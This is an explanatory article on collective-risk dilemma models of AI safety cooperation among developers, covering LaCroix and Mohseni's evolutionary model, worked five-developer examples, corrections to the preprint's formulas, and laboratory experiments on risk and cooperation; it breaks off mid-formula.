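# Collective-risk dilemma models of catastrophic AI development

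## What is a collective-risk dilemma?

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which a group can be sure of avoiding a shared disaster only if enough of its members contribute. The term "game" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one actor's choice depends on what others choose. Each member has something of value and decides whether to give up part of it. If enough members do, the danger passes and everyone keeps what they have left, including those who gave up nothing. If too few do, everyone may lose what they have left, with a probability set in advance.

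Manfred Milinski and four colleagues introduced the game in 2008, in an experiment on preventing dangerous climate change. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) uses a version of it to study when artificial intelligence (AI) researchers will follow voluntary safety and ethics norms. The game suits this question because a large enough AI catastrophe would strike careful and careless developers alike, so no developer could protect itself through its own caution alone.

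### Free-riding and the prisoner's dilemma

A public good, such as clean air or national defence, benefits everybody whether or not they helped to pay for it. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the paying to others, which economists call free-riding. Suppose that five people each hold 100 and may each put 10 into a common pot, which an organiser triples and divides equally among all five. A contribution of 10 then yields 30 for the group but only 6 for the person who made it, so each person is 4 better off keeping the money, whatever the others do. They end with 100 each if they all keep their money, 20 less than if they had all contributed.

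Such a situation is a social dilemma, which LaCroix and Mohseni, following the psychologist Robyn Dawes, define by two conditions: each individual earns more by not cooperating than by cooperating, and everyone earns less when nobody cooperates than when everybody does. "Cooperate" means contributing one's share to the common effort, and "defect" means withholding it.

The best-known social dilemma has only two players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole; if both stay silent, both receive token sentences. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, so game theorists say that confessing dominates staying silent.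 Both therefore confess, and both do worse than if they had stayed silent.

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. It need not be good for any of the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both prisoners to confess. Both staying silent is not an equilibrium, because either prisoner could go free by confessing.

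### Adding a threshold and a risk

In the common-pot example, every contribution adds a little to the good, but many real goods are all or nothing. An international treaty, for instance, may take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified it. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984), Palfrey and Rosenthal modelled a group whose members can each make a fixed contribution, and which gets the good if enough of them do. They showed that it is an equilibrium for exactly the necessary number to contribute. McBride (2003), who credits them with the first model of this kind, adds that inefficient equilibria can exist alongside the efficient one.

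The collective-risk dilemma keeps the threshold, but the group is trying to hold on to what it already has, and failure brings a chance of loss rather than a certain loss. Most later models use the version in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011). Each of the N group members starts with the same holdings. A cooperator gives up a fraction c of them, and a defector gives up nothing. If the number of cooperators reaches the contribution threshold, written n* in AI papers and M in climate papers, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses it with probability r. LaCroix and Mohseni add a magnitude m, the share of holdings that a disaster destroys. They treat both r and m as the actors' beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong.

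### Five developers

Suppose five AI developers each have 100 units of whatever they would lose in a catastrophe. A developer who takes precautions gives up 10. If at least three developers take precautions, there is no catastrophe. If fewer than three do, there is a 50% chance that all five lose everything they have left. They choose at the same time, and none can control what the others do.

How much each of the five players can expect to keep depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four take precautions. If the group falls short, a player holding 100 keeps 50 on average, and a player holding 90 keeps 45.

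| Others who take precautions | Expected holdings if it takes them | Expected holdings if it does not | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 50 | do not |
| 1 | 45 | 50 | do not |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | take them |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | do not |
| 4 | 90 | 100 | do not |

In the table, each developer expects 50 if nobody takes precautions. A developer that took precautions alone would give up 10 without reducing the risk, and would expect only 45. No developer gains by acting alone, so "nobody contributes" is an equilibrium.

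When exactly three developers take precautions, each of the three has 90. If one of them stopped, only two would remain and it would expect 50, so it continues. Each of the other two developers has 100 and would drop to 90 by joining, so no developer changes its choice in this case either.

No other number of contributors is stable. A lone contributor does better by stopping, which raises their payoff from 45 to 50. With two contributors, either would gain by stopping, and any of the three non-contributors would gain much more by joining, going from 50 to 90. With four or five, the group has more contributors than it needs, so any one of them can stop and go from 90 to 100.

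There are ten ways for exactly three of the five developers to contribute. In each, the group's expected total payoff is 470, compared with 250 if nobody contributes and 450 if everybody does. Universal contribution is not the best outcome for the group because the fourth and fifth contributions don't reduce the risk any further. Each developer prefers the arrangements in which it is one of the two that don't contribute, so the five still have reason to disagree about who should contribute even when they all want to avert the disaster.

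The papers differ slightly in how they count a cooperator's losses. Santos and Pacheco describe members losing whatever they have left in a disaster, as here, but their payoff formula, like that of LaCroix and Mohseni, subtracts the full cost of cooperating whether or not disaster strikes. A developer that contributes in vain then expects 40 instead of 45, but the equilibria stay the same.

The pattern also holds when players can choose how much to give. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a study of language models playing the game, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) proved that when a shortfall does not make disaster certain, there are only two kinds of equilibrium: either nobody contributes, or the group hits its target exactly and no player contributes more than the risk multiplied by its holdings. If the group falls short, anyone who contributed would have done better by contributing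 nothing. If it exceeds the target, someone can contribute a little less and the group still succeeds. If it hits the target exactly, a player's best alternative is to contribute nothing and take the gamble, which is worth more only if its contribution exceeds the expected loss. The five developers easily meet this condition, since 10 is well under half of 100.

### The pivotal actor

Contributing is the better choice for a developer only in the third row of the table, where exactly two others take precautions. The developer is pivotal there because its choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold. By giving up 10, it removes a one-in-two chance of losing everything.

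This is the detail that summaries of the game tend to lose. LaCroix and Mohseni introduce their model as a case where "no one has an individual incentive to cooperate". That is true of the prisoner's dilemma and of the common pot, and false of the game that they go on to analyse. Santos and Pacheco write that rational players who face the dilemma once will defect, on the ground that defectors always earn more in mixed groups. The ground is sound. Huynh and colleagues prove a general form of it: short of certain disaster, whichever of two players in the same group gave less can expect to end with more. But the conclusion does not follow, because it swaps one comparison for another. Among the three contributors, each sees an outsider with 100 and has only 90 itself. It cannot get the 100 by copying the outsider, since its own withdrawal would sink the group and leave it expecting 50. What a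 rational player compares is its own two options, and for a pivotal player paying is the better one. (The comparison between neighbours matters in evolutionary versions of the game, where actors tend to copy whoever earns more.)

A collective-risk dilemma can be confused with a prisoner's dilemma because the four possible payoffs have the same order. The best is to hold back while the group succeeds (100), followed by contributing and succeeding (90), holding back and failing (50), and contributing and failing (45). In a prisoner's dilemma, a player chooses either between the best and second-best payoffs or between the third-best and worst, and defecting gives the higher payoff both times. The threshold adds a case in which the player's contribution decides whether the group succeeds, so contributing gives 90 and holding back gives 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same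 point with voters who must turn out in sufficient numbers to win an election, where defection "does not quite dominate".

Changing the risk doesn't turn the five-developer game into an exact prisoner's dilemma either. If the risk were below 10 per cent, defecting would dominate, because even a pivotal developer would rather take the risk than pay 10. But each developer would then expect more than 90 if nobody paid, which is better than the 90 each would have if all paid, so there would be no dilemma.

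So the game combines two problems, free-riding and coordination. Free-riding is a problem because developers that stay out do best when the group is going to succeed anyway. Coordination is a problem because the game has several stable outcomes, and the developers must settle on the same one. A developer that expects nobody else to act has good reason to do nothing, although all five would be better off if any three acted together. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* describes both problems, as the temptation to free-ride and the chance of cooperating in vain.

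In practice a developer will seldom know how many others have taken precautions, so it must guess. In Santos and Pacheco's accounting, precautions always cost 10 and a pivotal contribution saves 50 on average, so taking precautions is worthwhile if the chance of being pivotal is greater than one in five. Suppose each of the other four developers has a 50 per cent chance of taking precautions. The chance that exactly two do, which would make the developer pivotal, is 37.5 per cent, so paying is the better bet. If each of the others has only a 10 per cent chance of taking precautions, the developer's chance of being pivotal drops to about 5 per cent, because the group will almost surely fail even if it contributes. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the figure is again about 5 per cent, because the group will almost surely succeed without it. In both cases a self-interested developer keeps its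 10.

Uncertainty about what others will do can bring back the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. If the cost of precautions rises from 10 to 25, a developer that knew it was pivotal would still take them, since 75 is better than 50. But if it knows only that the other four each take precautions independently with the same probability, then taking precautions is not worthwhile, whatever that probability is. This helps to explain why LaCroix and Mohseni, whose actors meet in randomly drawn groups, find that their model sometimes behaves like a prisoner's dilemma. That is one of four patterns they report. In two of the others, universal defection and a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable.

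### From climate to AI

Milinski and colleagues tested the threshold game in a laboratory with real money. Six players each had €40 and could pay into a climate account over ten rounds. If the account missed a target of €120, they risked losing their savings. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017), there are two equilibria among equal players who all give the same amount: everyone pays nothing, or everyone pays exactly €20. By a rule that Huynh and colleagues proved, the second requires a risk of at least one half. Groups in the experiment mostly reached the target only when the risk was high. Santos and Pacheco simplified the game to a single yes-or-no choice and placed it in a large population whose members meet in groups and imitate one another, to study which behaviour spreads over time. LaCroix and Mohseni used almost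 the same model but interpreted its symbols in terms of AI. They noted that researchers had applied the same formal tools to climate change, nuclear proliferation and water disputes, and warned that conclusions from those fields might not fully apply to AI.

### What a contribution is when the actors build AI

In the laboratory, a contribution is a sum of money. LaCroix and Mohseni use it to represent following a proposed norm of research or business practice. They note that an actor may have to spend extra time and money on precautions, or turn down profitable work that the norm forbids, such as a contract to develop autonomous weapons. For the five developers, the 10 could represent months of testing before a release, staff and computing power moved to safety research, or income given up by not building a system.

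It is less settled who the actors are. In the formal model, each actor is an individual researcher, the group is a laboratory, university department or team of collaborators, and the population is the global AI community. When LaCroix and Mohseni turn to policy, the actors become the 193 member states of UNESCO, and cooperating means ratifying its recommendation on the ethics of AI. Arithmetic like that of the five developers works in either case, but numbers that are plausible for researchers may not be plausible for states, because a researcher who declines a project and a state that ratifies a text give up very different things and have very different things at risk.

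Two simplifications matter more for AI than for the laboratory. First, the choice is all or nothing, whereas a real developer can test a little or a lot; Santos and Pacheco acknowledge this limit in their own model. Second, LaCroix and Mohseni assume that actors who say they will cooperate do so. That is a strong assumption for their subject, voluntary codes, which bind nobody and lack effective means of enforcement. One survey they cite counted 84 such codes. In the 2008 experiment, a player either paid into the account or did not, but a developer can sign a code, skip the precautions and keep its 10. If the other four count the signature as a contribution, they may believe that the group has reached three contributions when it has reached only two.

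## How does the 2020 model of AI cooperation work?

The five developers chose once, in a single group. In a 2020 preprint, LaCroix and Mohseni put the same game in a larger population. Its members play in many small groups, compare how well cooperators and defectors are doing, and sometimes switch from one to the other. The model predicts whether following an ethics or safety norm will spread through the population, die out, or persist among only some members.

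### Actors, groups and payoffs

The population has Z actors (researchers), who play in groups of N (laboratories or departments) and start with equal holdings, b. As before, cooperating costs a share c of those holdings, and if a group has too few cooperators, each member loses a share m with probability r. The contribution threshold n* is a fixed share p* of the group size, rounded up to a whole number. With a threshold of one half, a group of five needs three cooperators and a group of two needs one.

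That gives four expected payoffs:

| | Group reaches the threshold | Group falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b(1 − c) | b(1 − rm − c) |
| Defector | b | b(1 − rm) |

The payoffs depend on the probability and size of the loss only through their product rm, the share of its holdings that an actor expects to lose, so a one-in-ten chance of losing everything counts the same as a certain loss of a tenth. Cooperating costs cb in both columns, so a defector is always cb better off than a cooperator in the same group.

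LaCroix and Mohseni calculate the average payoff of each type by assuming that groups form at random. If a share x of the population cooperates, each of an actor's fellow group members is a cooperator with probability x, independently of the others. Real laboratories do not form this way, because people choose colleagues who share their standards. LaCroix and Mohseni acknowledge this and expect such sorting to help cooperation, since cooperators would meet each other more often.

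### How behaviour spreads

The population changes one actor at a time. At each step the model picks two actors at random, a "focal" actor and a "role model", and the focal actor may copy the role model's behaviour. The probability that it does so follows a formula known as the Fermi function, after the physicist Enrico Fermi:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(λ × (focal payoff − role model's payoff)))

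The intensity of selection, λ, sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. At λ = 0, a focal actor copies its role model with a probability of 50 per cent, whatever their payoffs. With the paper's values of λ = 5 and b = 1, it copies a role model whose payoff is 0.1 higher with a probability of 62 per cent, and one whose payoff is 0.5 higher with a probability of 92 per cent. It copies a role model whose payoff is 0.1 lower with a probability of 38 per cent, so actors sometimes change for the worse.

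The payoffs in this formula are the averages for cooperators and defectors over all the groups that could form. They don't depend on what has actually happened to the two actors, which matters a great deal when the harm is a catastrophe.

Actors also switch at random sometimes. The paper calls this mutation and interprets it as experiment, error or noise. It sets the mutation rate, μ, at 0.10, so payoffs play no part in about one step in ten. Without mutation, a population in which everyone defected would stay that way forever, since there would be no cooperator to copy.

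LaCroix and Mohseni summarise the process in two ways. The gradient of selection is the probability that the next step adds a cooperator minus the probability that it removes one. For a population with k cooperators it works out as:

G(k) = (1 − μ) × (k/Z) × ((Z − k)/(Z − 1)) × tanh(λ(Π_C − Π_D)/2)

Here Π_C and Π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and tanh always has the same sign as its input. Cooperation therefore tends to grow when cooperators earn more on average than defectors and to shrink when they earn less. Changing λ or μ alters the speed of this process but not its direction, hence the paper's claim that its qualitative results hold for any reasonable values of both.

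Chance can still move the population against the gradient, so the paper also computes the stationary distribution, the share of time that the population spends with each possible number of cooperators over the long run. Because of mutation, this distribution doesn't depend on where the population started.

In the simulations, Z is always 100. The group size ranges from 1 to 20, while r, m, c and p* can each take any value from 0 to 1. The authors say they care about whether cooperation tends to succeed, not about exact quantities.

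### When cooperation pays

All of the model's results follow from one inequality. Its derivation starts with a single actor and the number of cooperators among the other N − 1 members of its group.

If n* or more of them cooperate, the group succeeds without the actor's help, and cooperating just costs it cb. If n* − 2 or fewer cooperate, the group fails even with its help, and cooperating again costs it cb. Only if exactly n* − 1 of them cooperate is the actor pivotal. In that case cooperating costs cb and saves it an expected loss of rmb. Let P be the probability of that one case. Averaging over all the groups that might form gives:

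Π_C − Π_D = b × (rm × P − c)

Since b is positive, cooperation tends to spread when

**rm × P > c**

and to retreat when rm × P is smaller than c. In words, the expected loss that a pivotal actor prevents, multiplied by the chance of being pivotal, must exceed the cost of the precautions. With random grouping the chance of being pivotal is

P = (N − 1)! / ((n* − 1)! × (N − n*)!) × x^(n* − 1) × (1 − x)^(N − n*)

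where the first factor counts the ways of choosing n* − 1 cooperators from N − 1 group members.

One of the paper's proofs comes close to this form of the condition, though the paper never states it this way. The proof expresses the advantage of cooperating in terms of the share of cooperators whose groups succeed and the share of defectors whose groups succeed. The difference between these shares equals P, because an actor's own choice changes its group's result only when the actor is pivotal.

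The inequality also explains the extreme cases that the paper describes. If precautions cost everything an actor has (c = 1), no chance of being pivotal is high enough to justify them. If they cost nothing, any danger justifies them. If rm is zero, there is nothing to prevent, so precautions aren't worth any cost.

P, the probability that an actor is pivotal, depends on how many others cooperate. It is low when almost nobody or almost everybody else cooperates, and highest when the share of cooperators is (n* − 1)/(N − 1).

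With five developers and a threshold of three cooperators, the probability that one developer's choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold is P = 6x²(1 − x)², where x is the share of cooperators in the population. Precautions cost a tenth of a developer's holdings, and the expected loss from missing the threshold is half of them. Cooperating therefore gives a higher average payoff than not cooperating when P is above 0.2, which happens when x is between about 24 and 76 per cent.

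The lower figure is the coordination barrier. Below it, cooperators do worse than defectors and become rarer. The upper figure is the coexistence point, where the two types earn the same. It is stable because extra cooperators make everyone less likely to be pivotal, which favours defecting, while a loss of cooperators has the opposite effect. Some groups are still unsafe, because with 76 per cent cooperators in the population, about one in eleven random groups of five has fewer than three.

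### Four kinds of outcome

LaCroix and Mohseni find four patterns in their simulations:

1. Universal defection is the only stable state.
2. Universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable, but the population spends most of its time near universal defection.
3. The same two states are stable, but the population spends most of its time near the mixture.
4. Universal cooperation is the only stable state.

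The five-developer game can produce all four when only the cost of precautions changes. The figures below come from applying the paper's settings (Z = 100, λ = 5, μ = 0.10) to that game, with an expected loss of half of each developer's holdings, and do not appear in the paper.

| Cost of precautions, out of 100 | Number of cooperators (of 100) at which cooperation tends to grow | Long run |
|---|---|---|
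| 20 | none | usually fewer than 10 cooperate |
| 15 | 34 to 66 | below the barrier more than 90% of the time |
| 10 | 25 to 75 | above the barrier more than 99% of the time |
| 0.02 | 1 to 99 | usually more than 90 cooperate |

The gradients for precaution costs of 15 and 10 have the same shape, with a barrier and a coexistence point, but random changes in the population lead to opposite results. At a cost of 15, the barrier is high and the pull towards the mixture is weak, so random changes push the population back into defection far more easily than they lift it out. At a cost of 10, the barrier is lower and the pull is stronger, so random changes lift the population out of defection far more easily than they push it back. The model can therefore have a stable cooperative mixture that hardly ever occurs, which the gradient alone would not show.

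Universal cooperation requires a very low cost in this game, and the paper describes the pattern as rare. When nearly everyone cooperates, hardly anyone is pivotal, so someone can gain by defecting. In an unlimited population, universal cooperation could be the only stable state only if precautions were free or each group had a single member. In a population of 100, the last potential defector faces 99 cooperators and has a small chance of being pivotal. For the five developers, that chance is about 0.06 per cent, which by the inequality justifies a cost of up to 0.03 out of 100. If the groups had three members and a threshold of two, the chance would be about 2 per cent, and any cost below 0.99 out of 100 would be low enough.

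The inequality also allows two patterns not on the list. If a single cooperator is enough to save a group of two or more, there is no barrier, and cooperation can grow from almost nothing up to a coexistence point. If every member must cooperate, there is a barrier but no coexistence point, and a population that gets over the barrier reaches universal cooperation. The paper's proofs exclude both cases, but its simulations include the first. LaCroix and Mohseni's conference poster plots groups of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and with a threshold of one half, a group of two needs only one cooperator.

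### Errors in the preprint's formulas

Several formulas in the preprint's technical appendix contain mistakes that the authors do not mention, so rebuilding the model from the appendix gives strange results. The corrections below come from checking the appendix against the body of the paper and against simple cases. Θ is 1 if the group reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise.

| Quantity | Appendix | Corrected |
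|---|---|---|
| Holdings kept after a failure | b(1 − rm) × Θ | b(1 − rm) × (1 − Θ) |
| Average payoff of cooperators | a sum over all possible groups | the same sum, divided by x |
| Average payoff of defectors | a sum over all possible groups | the same sum, divided by 1 − x |
| Chance that a defector copies a cooperator | 1/(1 + e^(λ(Π_C − Π_D))) | 1/(1 + e^(λ(Π_D − Π_C))) |
| Chance that a cooperator copies a defector | 1/(1 + e^(λ(Π_D − Π_C))) | 1/(1 + e^(λ(Π_C − Π_D))) |
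| Stationary distribution | covers 1 to Z cooperators | covers 0 to Z cooperators |

The missing "one minus" in the first row reverses the effect of danger. Without it, before subtracting the cost, each member gets b(2 − rm) if the group succeeds and nothing if it fails, so success would be worth most when there was no danger. The main payoff equation in the body of the paper is correct, but the sentence explaining it also omits the "one minus".

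The undivided sums also make the majority type seem to do better when both types get the same payoff. Suppose that precautions are free and there is no danger, so everyone ends up with b. If a tenth of the population cooperates, the appendix gives an average of 0.1b for cooperators and 0.9b for defectors. Dividing each sum by that type's share of the population gives b for both.

The swapped signs make actors more likely to copy someone who earns *less* than they do. The copying rule in the body of the paper and the appendix's formula for the gradient both have the right sign. The paper's proofs rest on a lemma which concludes that cooperation spreads more readily when cooperators' relative payoff rises. That conclusion also has the right sign, but the formula quoted to support it implies the opposite.

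The last row omits the state with no cooperators, so the long-run tally excludes universal defection, one of the states the model is meant to assess.

The published results probably do not depend on these mistakes. With the undivided sums, a population of cooperators could always sustain itself, because the sum for a handful of defectors is close to zero whatever each of them earns. Universal defection could then never be the only stable state, but in the published results it often is. Swapping the signs as well would not reproduce the results either, because universal defection would then be unstable. The simulations must therefore have used different formulas from those in the appendix.

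These faults are in the preprint. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Synthese* in 2022 (LaCroix 2026, *Curriculum Vitae*). Readers should check the equations against the journal version before reusing them.

### From ethical norms to catastrophe

LaCroix and Mohseni had in mind codes on transparency, fairness, privacy, responsibility and the avoidance of harm, and did not build the model specifically for catastrophes. The "negative consequences" of failure could be a scandal or a loss of public trust, and m could be small. Reading the game as a model of an AI catastrophe requires further assumptions.

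One assumption is that the loss is nearly total for everyone affected, so m is close to 1. The cost c and the loss m are shares of the same holdings, so the choice of holdings affects both. If a developer spends a tenth of its annual budget on precautions and its holdings are that budget, c is 0.1. If its holdings include everything that its owners and staff would lose in a catastrophe, possibly their lives, c is tiny and the inequality is much easier to satisfy. Measuring the cost against the budget and the loss against everything would mix two different games.

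The model also assumes that a group that reaches its cooperation threshold faces no risk at all. For AI, this means that some number of careful developers would make a catastrophe impossible, whatever the others do. That may be plausible if the danger comes from a few leading companies and those companies are the ones cooperating. It is much less plausible if one careless developer could cause the disaster on its own, in which case the threshold would be the whole group.

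The assumption hardest to reconcile with the model is that a catastrophe would be global. Each group in the model has its own threshold and bears its own loss, so one laboratory can fail while another escapes. A global catastrophe would strike every laboratory at once. The whole population would then have to count as a single group, which changes the chance that any one actor would decide the outcome.

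### Can actors learn from a disaster that happens only once?

Imitation seems an odd way to model a terminal catastrophe. People copy a neighbour's method because they have seen it work, usually more than once, which isn't possible here. Careless people are visibly better off than careful ones until the catastrophe happens, and afterwards there may be no survivors.

The model's payoffs are expected values, so it can favour cooperation before anyone has experienced a failure. The quantities r and m are the *perceived* probability and magnitude of the loss, and the term b(1 − rm) accounts for that possible loss. When a focal actor compares itself with a role model, it compares what each type can expect to keep, given those beliefs. The inequality also applies without repetition, since a developer making one irreversible decision, who believes that each of the others will cooperate with probability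 x, faces the same test of whether rm × P exceeds c.

This answer works mathematically, but it makes the imitation harder to believe. If actors judge one another by what they can see, then until a disaster strikes, every cooperator in the five-developer game has 90 and every defector has 100, even in groups that fell short of the cooperation threshold. The comparison includes the cost of cooperating but not the expected loss, so defection spreads however great the danger is. Cooperation can spread only if actors judge their role models by a risk that has not yet materialised. But an actor that can estimate the risk, the size of the loss and its own chance of being pivotal has little need of a role model, since it could work out the better choice itself. In the catastrophic version, actors copy something more like an opinion about the danger than a practice that has been shown to work.

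That weakens one explanation LaCroix and Mohseni give for their results. In their policy discussion, they say that cooperation spreads as individuals observe other groups succeeding. But the copying rule compares the average cooperator with the average defector across the whole population, so a cooperator in a failing group is as likely to be copied as one in a successful group.

The explanation could still be right for limited, frequent harms. If careless laboratories regularly leaked data or had to withdraw products, other laboratories would see the losses and could learn from them. But when a catastrophe has not happened yet, a group that met its threshold looks the same from outside as one that fell short and escaped catastrophe by luck. When the risk is one half, half of the groups that fall short escape each time. If the catastrophe would be global, there is no separate group to observe.

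The stationary distribution is also harder to use for a one-time event, because it describes the very long run. In the version of the five-developer game where precautions cost 10, the population spends more than 99 per cent of its time above the barrier. But if it starts with universal defection, random changes take about 20,000 steps on average to bring it to 25 cooperators, the point at which cooperation begins to grow by itself. This figure, too, comes from applying the paper's settings to the example. With 100 actors, each would reconsider around 200 times, which would take more than sixteen years at one review a month. The delay hardly matters if the disaster can recur and the population carries on, but a one-time disaster may well happen before cooperation takes hold. In that case, the number of developers that cooperate at the start matters more than the long-run average.

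## Does a higher perceived risk of catastrophe bring more cooperation?

In the model, a higher perceived risk increases cooperation only above a certain level. Below that level, defectors earn more than cooperators however many actors cooperate, so extra risk changes nothing. Above it, extra risk makes cooperation easier to start and raises the share of actors who end up cooperating. Experiments with real money support the general finding that higher risk increases cooperation, but whether this holds for AI also depends on how actors judge a total loss, how far they disagree about the danger, and whether their actions change it.

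### The ratio of cost to risk

In Santos and Pacheco's version of the game, the magnitude m is always 1, so the condition for cooperation to spread, rm × P > c, simplifies to P > c/r. Halving the cost of precautions, c, lowers the cost-to-risk ratio c/r as much as doubling the perceived risk, r, does. P, the chance of being pivotal, does not depend on c or r.

In their main example, groups of six need three cooperators and precautions cost a tenth of an actor's holdings. A member is pivotal if two of the other five cooperate, so P = 10x²(1 − x)³, where x is the share of cooperators in the population. This chance peaks at about 0.35, when 40 per cent cooperate. Cooperation can therefore spread only if 0.1/r is below 0.35, which means that r must exceed about 0.29. Above that level the equation P = c/r has two solutions, the coordination barrier and the coexistence point. Solving it for several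 risks gives these figures:

| Perceived risk r | Coordination barrier | Coexistence point | Groups that reach three cooperators at the coexistence point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | none | no stable cooperation |
| 0.30 | 34% | 46% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 63% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 70% | 93% |
| 1.00 | 12% | 74% | 95% |

Most of the gain in cooperation comes just above the minimum risk. Raising the risk from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 17 percentage points to the coexistence point, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 11, because each additional cooperator makes the others less likely to be pivotal.

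A higher perceived risk also lowers the minimum share of actors who must cooperate for cooperation to survive, but not to zero. Even if every actor is certain that failure means ruin, cooperation dies out when fewer than 12 per cent cooperate, because someone who cooperates almost alone can't prevent the catastrophe.

Past the barrier, a higher risk can lead to fewer disasters. At a risk of 0.25, nobody cooperates and a quarter of groups suffer a disaster. At a risk of 1, every group that falls short of the target suffers one, but only about 5 per cent of groups fall short at the coexistence point.

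These results depend heavily on the sharp threshold. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) studies dangers that fall gradually as a group contributes more. If disaster is certain when nobody contributes, and its probability falls in a straight line to zero when everyone gives up everything, a player facing the danger alone would contribute half of its holdings. Two players would contribute a third each, and six would contribute a seventh each, which leaves the probability of disaster at 86 per cent. If the danger started below 86 per cent, the six would contribute nothing. Players respond to how much their own contribution lowers the danger, so even a high risk brings hardly any cooperation if each contribution barely reduces it.

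### How errors help a small population over the barrier

Santos and Pacheco also apply their example to a population of 50 in which actors switch behaviour at random in about one step in a hundred. When the perceived risk is high, cooperators are in the majority most of the time, wherever the population started. Random switches can carry the population over the barrier to cooperation because the population is small. At a risk of 1, cooperation grows by itself once eight of the 50 actors cooperate. In a population of thousands, hundreds of actors would have to switch in the same direction.

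The two authors conclude that chance makes the barrier irrelevant. That is right in the long run, but crossing the barrier can take a long time, and a higher perceived risk shortens the wait. With their settings, a population of defectors takes on average about 2,000 steps to reach the point where cooperation grows by itself if the risk is 1, and about 5,000 steps if the risk is 0.5. These two figures are calculated from the paper's formulas and do not appear in it. Each of the 50 actors would reconsider its choice about 40 times in the first case and 100 times in the second. At one review a month, that is more than three years and more than eight years.

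### What people do when the risk rises

Milinski and colleagues designed a 2008 experiment to answer this question. Groups of six students, each with €40, had to pay a total of €120 into a climate account. If a group missed the target, its members had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all the money they had kept. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one of ten did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. The groups that failed at 90 per cent had contributed nearly the full amount and still faced a 90 per cent chance of losing the rest of their money.

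The level of risk also determines whether players gain financially by reaching the target. A player who pays a fair share in a successful group ends with €20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €4 at a risk of 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Groups facing a 10 per cent risk were therefore better off missing the target, and those facing 50 per cent gained nothing on average by reaching it. Only the 90 per cent risk posed a real dilemma, and half of the groups facing it missed the target. The samples were also small. Five groups succeeded at 90 per cent and one at 50 per cent, but if the two risks had the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven.

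Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, collected far more data and kept both of their risks high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. They recruited 286 people in Spain to play one round a day online for 28 days. Every day each player received 100 points and joined a new group of six, which had to collect 300 points. A group that fell short had a 90 or 60 per cent chance of losing its remaining points for that day. Some players faced the higher risk for 14 days and then the lower one, and the others faced them in the opposite order.

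Groups reached the target 75 per cent of the time under the higher risk and 48 per cent under the lower one. Average contributions were much closer, at 52 and 48 points. The threshold magnifies small differences because a group whose members give 48 points each, rather than 52, misses the target and wastes all 288 points.

Szekely and colleagues also changed the risk during the experiment. When it rose from 60 to 90 per cent, contributions immediately reached the level of players who had faced 90 per cent from the start. When it fell, contributions declined slowly, by about a third of a point a day. The researchers attribute the slow decline to social norms, which were stronger under high risk and so took time to weaken.

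That explanation has not held up well. Largely the same team repeated the experiment in June 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, with 293 new players from the same population. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) reports that contributions this time dropped immediately when the risk fell, to 45 points, below the 50 given by players who started with the lower risk. The researchers suggest that the pandemic may have taught people to treat cooperation as something to do only while the danger lasts, but they could not test this.

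The effect of the risk itself did survive. The table gives the share of groups that reached the target, as estimated by Vriens and colleagues:

| Year and order of risks | At 60% risk | At 90% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, lower risk first | 49% | 67% |
| 2018, higher risk first | 47% | 82% |
| 2020, lower risk first | 62% | 81% |
| 2020, higher risk first | 31% | 78% |

All four comparisons point the same way, and because both orders agree, practice cannot explain the difference.

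It is less clear that people cooperated for the reasons the model assumes. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the 2018 and 2020 data, together with two experiments on a different game, to estimate how much weight players gave to their own payoffs, their personal norms (their sense of what one ought to do) and their expectations of others. Players gave the least weight to payoffs and tended to give the most to personal norms. Szekely and colleagues had already found something similar by asking players what they would give in various situations. When most of the group gave little and thought that was enough, players offered 34 points on average. When most of the group gave little but believed that everyone should give at least half, players offered 49, even though that belief had no effect on anyone's payoff.

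These results suggest that a higher risk increases cooperation partly by changing what people think is right and what they expect from one another. That could help AI developers overcome a coordination barrier if they agree about the danger. But unlike AI developers, the players in these experiments read the exact probability in their instructions and saw new losses every few days.

### Is a small chance of extinction like a certain small loss?

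In LaCroix and Mohseni's formula, the probability and size of a loss matter only through their product, rm, so players respond to a one-in-ten chance of losing everything as they would to a certain loss of a tenth. Many people would give up more to avoid the gamble. Hagel and colleagues modelled players who dislike variation in their payoffs as well as a low average. These players contributed more than risk-neutral players, who consider only the average, and even mild risk aversion could make a large difference. Players who liked risk behaved much like neutral ones, since neutral players were already contributing little.

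A different assumption changes the formula itself. In Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022), *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, the value of holdings to an actor grows with their logarithm, so that losing half hurts as much whether one starts with 100 or with 50. Putting that assumption into the condition for cooperation gives

r × P × (−ln(1 − m)) > −ln(1 − c)

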